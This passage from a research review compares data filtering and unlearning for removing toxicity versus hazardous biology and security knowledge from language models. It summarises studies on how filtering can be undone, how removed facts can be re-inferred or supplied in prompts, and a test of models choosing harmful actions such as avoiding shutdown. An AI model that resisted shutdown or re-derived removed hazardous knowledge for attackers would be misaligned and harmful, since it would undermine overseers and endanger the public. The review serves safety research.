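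O'Brien and colleagues make clear that this is a conjecture. It is plausible, but the experiments behind it measured different things. Filtering did reduce toxicity in models that received no further treatment, both in Welbl and colleagues' experiments and in the first row of the table above. The disadvantage appeared only when researchers steered the models or trained them to behave well. The biology experiments mostly tested what a model could answer, not how well it learned to refuse. Some of the apparent contrast between knowledge and propensities may therefore come from the difference in tests.

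The conjecture would be wrong about propensities if filtering durably prevented a model from developing one, even after retraining or under a hostile prompt. It would be wrong about knowledge if filtered models regularly worked out the missing facts from permitted text. It would also need revision if a model had to know hazardous facts to learn to refuse questions about them, because knowledge would then behave much like toxicity.

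### Tests of the conjecture in 2026

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a different propensity, acting against the wishes of the people in charge. They used O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model as their baseline and trained another of the same size on data with most discussions of AI removed, including stories about evil machines. Each test question described a situation and offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them harmful but useful to the assistant, such as avoiding shutdown.

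The unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time and the filtered one 31%. On a second set of questions, filtering reduced the rate from 40% to 22%. So filtering can weaken a propensity, but adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI, without any filtering, reduced the rates far more, to 9% and 6%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little preference either way.

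After ordinary safety training, a model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AI chose the harmful action less often than the unfiltered model. This resembles the result with 4chan and supports the idea that bad examples can make later training more effective. But the models were choosing between two written options, which may be weak evidence of how a model would act in a real task.

Image generators provide a looser comparison. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that removing unsafe images from the training data reduced unsafe output with almost no loss of quality, but that models trained on no unsafe images still produced some. Later fine-tuning on safe images alone raised the rate of unsafe output for every model. The advantage of training on no unsafe images over training on 10% shrank from 9.8 to 6.9 percentage points. The benefit of filtering therefore partly survived fine-tuning,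 which fits neither a strict version of the conjecture nor the view that filtering is useless against propensities.

Rathi and Radford came closest to testing whether a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

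They suggest that the first of these models learned to recognize unfamiliar words, which is an easy way to identify a medical question. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on clean text has still seen most of the words in an insult. It is also limited for knowledge, because the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could not easily make them refuse questions about one and answer those about the other.

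That limitation matters for biology, where a useful model should discuss vaccines but refuse to help make a virus more dangerous. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues for keeping the hazardous sentences and putting a special marker before them during further training, much as Maini and colleagues tagged harmful passages. It finds that refusals become more precise as a model retains more of the hazardous field. Knowing the material therefore helps with refusal for both toxic text and hazardous biology, which counts against a simple division between knowledge and propensities.

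The best-supported part of the conjecture is that filtering can make a model unable to answer. Maiwald and colleagues found that when they removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mainly on those families, which fits the claim that precise knowledge depends on a small part of the data. But they also reversed the effect with a small amount of retraining, so filtering can be easy to undo. A developer who releases the weights may still prefer a model that lacks the knowledge, since an attacker can remove refusals too. A developer who keeps the weights private has more reason to want a model that understands the material and refuses precisely.

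### What developers disclose

Data filtering has become common, though not necessarily for removing hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford, one of whom works at Anthropic, write that most leading laboratories include basic data filtering in their safety work. They also cite a 2025 study at Anthropic that, like O'Brien and colleagues, found document filtering effective against knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That study is not evidence that Anthropic uses the method in its products.

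O'Brien and colleagues looked at public statements from several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. None of the developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, how they had done it or how well the filtering had worked. So when a developer says it filtered "harmful content", outsiders can't tell whether it means pornography, insults or papers on pathogens.

The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes removing sexual content and personal data before training. It leaves filters for individual harms to future work and does not mention a filter for hazardous biology.

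Developers of specialized biology models have been clearer about what they exclude. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Because anyone can download such models and most viral sequences are public, Maiwald and colleagues recommend also controlling access to the models or to the most dangerous data.

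## How toxicity and hazardous knowledge differ as things to remove

A few researchers have tried the same unlearning methods on both toxicity and hazardous knowledge, which allows a fairer comparison than results from different models and years.

### One framework for both

*Split, Unlearn, Merge* (Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) treated removing toxicity and removing hazardous knowledge as one problem. Its framework, SPUNGE, splits the forget set into parts, unlearns each part in a separate copy of the model and merges the copies. For toxicity, the parts were toxic statements about Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. For hazardous knowledge, they were biology and computer security. The merging step ignores small changes to the weights. Where a weight rose in some copies and fell in others, it averages only the changes in the direction with the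 larger total change.

SPUNGE splits the forget set and relies on an existing unlearning method, and Kadhe and colleagues tried two on Zephyr-7B. RMU alone lowered the share of toxic continuations on ToxiGen's prompts about minorities from 20.5% to 14.6%, and splitting the forget set lowered it further to 9.9%. Subtracting a task vector instead lowered it to 5.7%, or 3.9% with splitting. Splitting also lowered the RMU-trained model's score on WMDP biology from 31.3% to 27.6%, but both scores are so close to guessing that the gain means little.

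The same technique helped with both targets, but the underlying methods did not do equally well on each. Subtracting a task vector removed 72% of the toxic continuations, while RMU removed only 29%. RMU worked on hazardous knowledge, but in preliminary experiments subtracting a task vector failed to remove that knowledge without hurting general performance. Kadhe and colleagues give no figures for that failure. One possible reason is that a model fine-tuned on virology papers also gets better at biology and scientific prose in general, so subtracting what it learned removes those improvements too.

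The toxicity results probably overstate how well both methods work, because the classifier that graded the output was trained on ToxiGen, the same dataset that supplied the forget set. Average accuracy on ten general tests barely changed, but after task vector subtraction, Llama2-7B's score on school math problems fell from 15.0% to 8.1%.

### An objective for each

Atil and colleagues cite Kadhe and colleagues' work as an example of treating toxicity and hazardous knowledge as one problem. Their own variant of RMU, designed for hazardous knowledge, compares the directions of internal vectors instead of the distances between them. It reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while an objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6 to 24%, depending on the model. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original toxicity.

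The toxicity objective relies on linear probes. Atil and colleagues chose nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts of the model, and trained a probe at each to find the toxic direction, a vector d. If h is the layer's internal vector for the last token of a toxic text, then

forget loss = average over toxic texts of the sum, over the nine layers, of (h · d)²

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (2, 1). Then h · d is 2, and this layer adds 4 to the loss. If training moves h to (0.8, −0.6), h is at right angles to d, and the layer adds nothing. A retain loss keeps the vectors for Wikipedia text pointing in their original directions.

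Training had to cover several layers because the toxic direction changes with depth. For most pairs of layers in Llama 3.1, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, with the lowest values among the early layers. At a similarity of 0.5, moving a vector 4 units along one layer's direction moves it only 2 units along the other's. Training on one or two layers left toxicity almost unchanged. Training on three or more reduced it more on average, though the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number.

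This explains why a single-layer method might fail on toxicity, but it doesn't show that toxicity differs from hazardous knowledge in this respect. Atil and colleagues did not measure whether the directions for hazardous biology also change with depth, and they did not try the nine-layer objective on WMDP.

The results were also uneven. The table gives their combined score, which is success at unlearning multiplied by general ability, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

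| Model | Hazardous knowledge: original → their method | Toxicity: original → RMU | Toxicity: original → their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.34 → 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 → 0.33 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.43 → 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.35 |

The zero for Llama means its MMLU score fell to about the level of guessing, so the method wrecked the model. Only Llama improved by more than 0.03 on toxicity, and it was the only model on which Atil and colleagues compared groups of layers. All four models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

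It is also unclear whether the toxicity objective removes anything. It uses the same geometry as early attempts to remove gender from word embeddings, after which a word's neighbours still revealed the bias. A newly trained probe might find toxicity along another direction, and Atil and colleagues report no relearning test.

Together, the two papers suggest that a method's success with one target is a poor predictor of its success with the other. They don't explain why, but part of the reason probably lies outside the model, in how people recognize each harm, how much of it they can tolerate and who is trying to cause it.

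### Who can judge the output

Most people can recognize an insult, though they sometimes get it wrong, especially when they don't know the writer's dialect. A reader's reaction is part of what makes an insult harmful, so asking readers from the right community comes close to measuring the harm itself.

Unlike toxicity, hazard depends on whether the text is correct. Two protocols for growing cells might differ only in the incubation temperature, with one keeping the cells alive and the other killing them. A layperson would find the two equally alarming, although only one is useful. A correct protocol may also be useless to a novice who cannot keep a culture free of contamination but valuable to someone with a year of laboratory training, and a label on the text alone cannot record that difference.

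This affects training as well as testing. Atil and colleagues trained their toxicity probes on texts that people had labelled. An equivalent set for biology would need experts to mark which passages would help an attacker, but WMDP's biology forget set consists of papers on the relevant topics. A method trained on it learns to recognize the subject rather than the hazard, which may be one reason RMU damages a model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

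### How much failure is tolerable

The harm from toxicity depends mostly on how often a model produces it. If a chatbot writes a million replies a day and the share of insulting ones falls from 1% to 0.1%, it sends 9,000 fewer insulting replies every day. The model still isn't completely safe, but the improvement is roughly proportional to the drop in the rate.

An attacker seeking hazardous knowledge may need only one correct answer. Suppose the attacker can ask the same question 100 times, and each answer has the same independent chance of being correct. If unlearning lowers that chance from 10% to 1%, the rate of correct answers falls by 90%, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one falls only from nearly 100% to 63%. The toxicity probability in RealToxicityPrompts is likewise the chance of at least one toxic output across repeated samples, so this kind of measure fits an attacker's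 situation better than that of an ordinary user who reads a single reply.

But the attacker also has to know which of the 100 answers is correct. In computer security this can be easy, because the attacker can run attack code on a test machine and see whether it works. In biology each attempt may take weeks, so 99 plausible wrong answers are a considerable obstacle. The same difficulty of judging hazard that hinders researchers also protects the public here.

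Long procedures also make partial unlearning more useful than the figure of 63% suggests. If a protocol has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets the whole protocol right about 36% of the time. If unlearning lowers per-step accuracy to 80%, that share falls to about 1%. This assumes the errors are independent and the attacker can't correct any of them. A trained biologist could correct some, so the benefit is probably largest against novices.

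A single toxic output can also do grave damage if it is a credible threat or encourages a vulnerable person to self-harm, so a low average rate is not enough in those cases. But Perspective and similar classifiers mostly measure ordinary rudeness, and a low average rate is a sensible target for that.

### Who wants the output

Most people who get offensive output from a chatbot typed an ordinary request. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal about toxicity from ordinary prompts, and suppressing offensive output may be enough to protect these users.

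Hazardous knowledge does little damage to someone who comes across it by accident. The main risk comes from people who look for it, and they will rephrase a refused question, retrain a model they have downloaded or paste in the missing material. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call the last of these ununlearning. They argue that even a model that meets the strict retraining standard can act as if it knew the forgotten material once someone supplies it in the prompt, so developers would still have to filter inputs and outputs. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models also acted as if they knew the missing material when given summaries of the missing papers.

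Some people also deliberately seek the toxic text that a model has supposedly lost the ability to produce. For example, someone who wants thousands of abusive messages, each tailored to its victim, has a reason to use a model instead of writing them by hand. To stop that person, detoxification would have to resist retraining, just as unlearning must. The detoxification research described earlier mostly dealt with readers who come across toxic text by accident, so we can learn little from its results about stopping a determined harasser.

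### When A and B imply C

Even if unlearning deletes a fact completely, a model may be able to work it out again. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give this example:

- **A:** Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- **B:** Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.
- **C:** Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.

If a model loses only C, anyone who gets A and B out of it can infer C. The inference could be wrong, since Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, but a good guess is often enough.

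There are only a few ways to prevent this. Unlearning A or B works, but the model loses a fact nobody objected to. Removing its ability to draw inferences would make it useless. Training it not to draw this one inference leaves both premises in place and would probably only suppress the inference, so rephrasing the prompt or retraining the model could bring it back.

Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned when it no longer follows, by a given list of rules, from anything the model still knows. The more separate ways there are to deduce the target fact, the more harmless facts have to be removed with it. If ten separate pairs of facts each imply the target, the model has to lose at least one fact from every pair. That means losing at least ten harmless facts, and there are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to choose one from each pair.

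They tested this on an invented world of 100 people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical details and 48 rules for inferring one relationship from others. After fine-tuning four models on these facts, they tried to make each model unlearn 55 of the relationships, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a method called Who's Harry Potter, which steers the model's output away from that of a copy overtrained on the target.

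The two measures were how much of a sufficient set of facts the model had lost, and how many of the other facts it had kept. No method reached an average of 0.8 on both. Gradient ascent could remove the single target fact with little other damage, but when it removed at least 80% of a sufficient set, the best result, on Llama2-7B, kept only 77% of the other facts.

The damage was greatest to knowledge closely related to the target. On the two larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of birthplaces, jobs and other biographical details, but only about 60% of the family relationships it wasn't meant to remove. RMU's effect on virology looks similar.

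The test was artificial because the models had learned the facts by fine-tuning, which may make facts easier to remove. Wu and colleagues also measured only whether the premises survived, not whether the model could combine them.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, repeated the exercise with relationships in the Harry Potter novels, which large models had learned in pretraining. A model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings because Arthur is the father of both, or because Molly is the mother of both. The researchers search a model for such routes, then remove the set of facts that blocks all of them and has the lowest total model confidence, called a minimum cut.

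Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that he is Ginny's, 0.9 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that she is Ginny's. Removing all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.1. Removing only the two about Ginny removes 1.3, which is enough to block both routes to inferring that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and it leaves the facts about Ron's parents in the model.

The next table shows the results of removing 100 target facts with NPO and ordinary training on a retain set. "Routes broken" runs from 0 to 1. A route counts as fully broken if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the route's weakest fact has fallen. "Nearby answers kept" is the share of related facts for which the model's answer did not change.

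| What the model unlearned | Gemma 4 31B: routes broken | Gemma 4 31B: nearby answers kept | Qwen 3.5 27B: routes broken | Qwen 3.5 27B: nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The targets only | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| The targets and a minimum cut | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

On Qwen, the cut breaks most of the routes with modest side effects. On Gemma, much of the support for the targets remains after the cut. Removing everything works on Gemma but destroys most of the model's knowledge of the surrounding story. With plain gradient ascent, scores on the nearby answers and on a separate reasoning test both fell to zero.

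More targets made the problem harder. Averaged over five unlearning methods on Qwen, the score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Some of this drop may come from the search, which probably found a smaller share of the routes for the later targets. On Gemma, the search found only about half as many valid routes as the researchers found in a map of the relationships that they had built separately from the novels. Hazardous biology contains far more than 200 facts, and nobody has such a map of it.

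A second name for something can also be a route to removed knowledge. A model that has unlearned a fact about aspirin might still give it to someone who asks about acetylsalicylic acid. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of leak, tests models with several rules of inference, including the rule that whatever is true of a thing is true of it under any name.

Filtering the training data does not fully avoid the problem. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports that language models can piece together information that no single training document contains. A model trained only on the outcomes of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, without any examples in the prompt.

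Hazardous facts are rare, which gives them one advantage as targets for removal. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them some ten times as often as the rest. After gradient ascent on questions about the people's employers, the smallest model answered such questions badly for both the frequent and the rare biographies, but it still completed the frequent ones about 20 points better. The researchers found the same pattern with real facts in a 7-billion-parameter model.

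The premises may be harder to unlearn than the conclusion. If C is a rare finding about a dangerous virus, A and B may be textbook biology that appears thousands of times in the training data. Preventing the model from inferring C then means unlearning the kind of common knowledge that is hardest to unlearn and that legitimate users need most. Unlearning also depends on how facts appear together. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) finds that unlearning works better when the facts to forget and the facts to keep come from clearly separate passages, but a research paper often mixes the two in one paragraph.

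A model can also reconstruct insults after unlearning them, since it needs only everyday words and a context that prompts hostility. Making that impossible would mean removing much of the language, so unlearning is not a useful way to prevent it.

### Is toxicity a style?

The distinction between toxicity as style and hazardous knowledge as content holds for only some text. It holds for "The museum closes at five, you idiot", because an editor can remove the insult without losing any information.

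A sentence like "Women are too caring to run a company" contains no rude word, and politer wording would leave the stereotype untouched because the offence lies in the claim. Kadhe and colleagues call this implicit toxicity and note that it can even sound positive. Coded insults depend on knowledge still more directly. Neo-Nazis use the number 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A model has to know this specific fact to use the code or recognize it.

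Kadhe and colleagues found some evidence that implicit and explicit toxicity need separate treatment. Their forget set for Llama2-7B mixed stereotypes with obscene and abusive comments. When they subtracted one task vector for the whole mixture, the share of toxic output fell from 16.0% to 8.4% on ToxiGen, which mostly tests implicit toxicity, and from 6.4% to 3.2% on RealToxicityPrompts. When they unlearned the two kinds separately and merged the results, the shares fell to 4.8% and 2.0% instead.

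If toxicity were a single manner of speaking, we would have less reason to expect splitting it to help this much. But splitting may also just have made the unlearning stronger. It gave better toxicity scores than the single vector, but it also reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 15.0% to 4.2%, while the single vector reduced it to 11.4%.

Toxic text also teaches a model things unrelated to toxicity. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), a survey of ways to combine models, reports that later work on task vectors found that a vector learned from toxic text also holds general language and storytelling skills. One method, Ext-Sub, therefore splits the vector into a general part and a destructive part at right angles to it, and subtracts only the destructive part. This suggests that some of the toxicity can be separated from the other things the model learns from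 toxic text.

Toxicity involves knowledge, but developers usually want the model to keep that knowledge. A moderator or a parent may need to ask what 88 means in a username. Detoxification has to change whether the model uses the code against someone. With hazardous biology, a developer who releases the weights cannot rely on changing only how the model uses its knowledge, because an attacker can reverse the change. Whether the developer needs to remove the knowledge itself therefore distinguishes the two targets better than whether they are style or content.

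The other half of the slogan is also too simple, because hazardous ability includes skill as well as facts. Laboratory work like that in Hong and colleagues' trial takes practical skill, and a model can have skills too. Finding a flaw in an unfamiliar program means reading code, guessing where its author was careless and trying things out, and a programmer uses the same skill to fix the flaw. Barez and colleagues count computer security among the areas where a model might rebuild a lost ability from harmless knowledge.

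In this respect, hacking resembles toxicity more than virology. A model could get better at hacking by practising on ordinary code, without reading anything that a filter would remove. A developer can put the papers that describe a particular virus in a forget set, but there is no comparable set of documents for the skill of finding mistakes.
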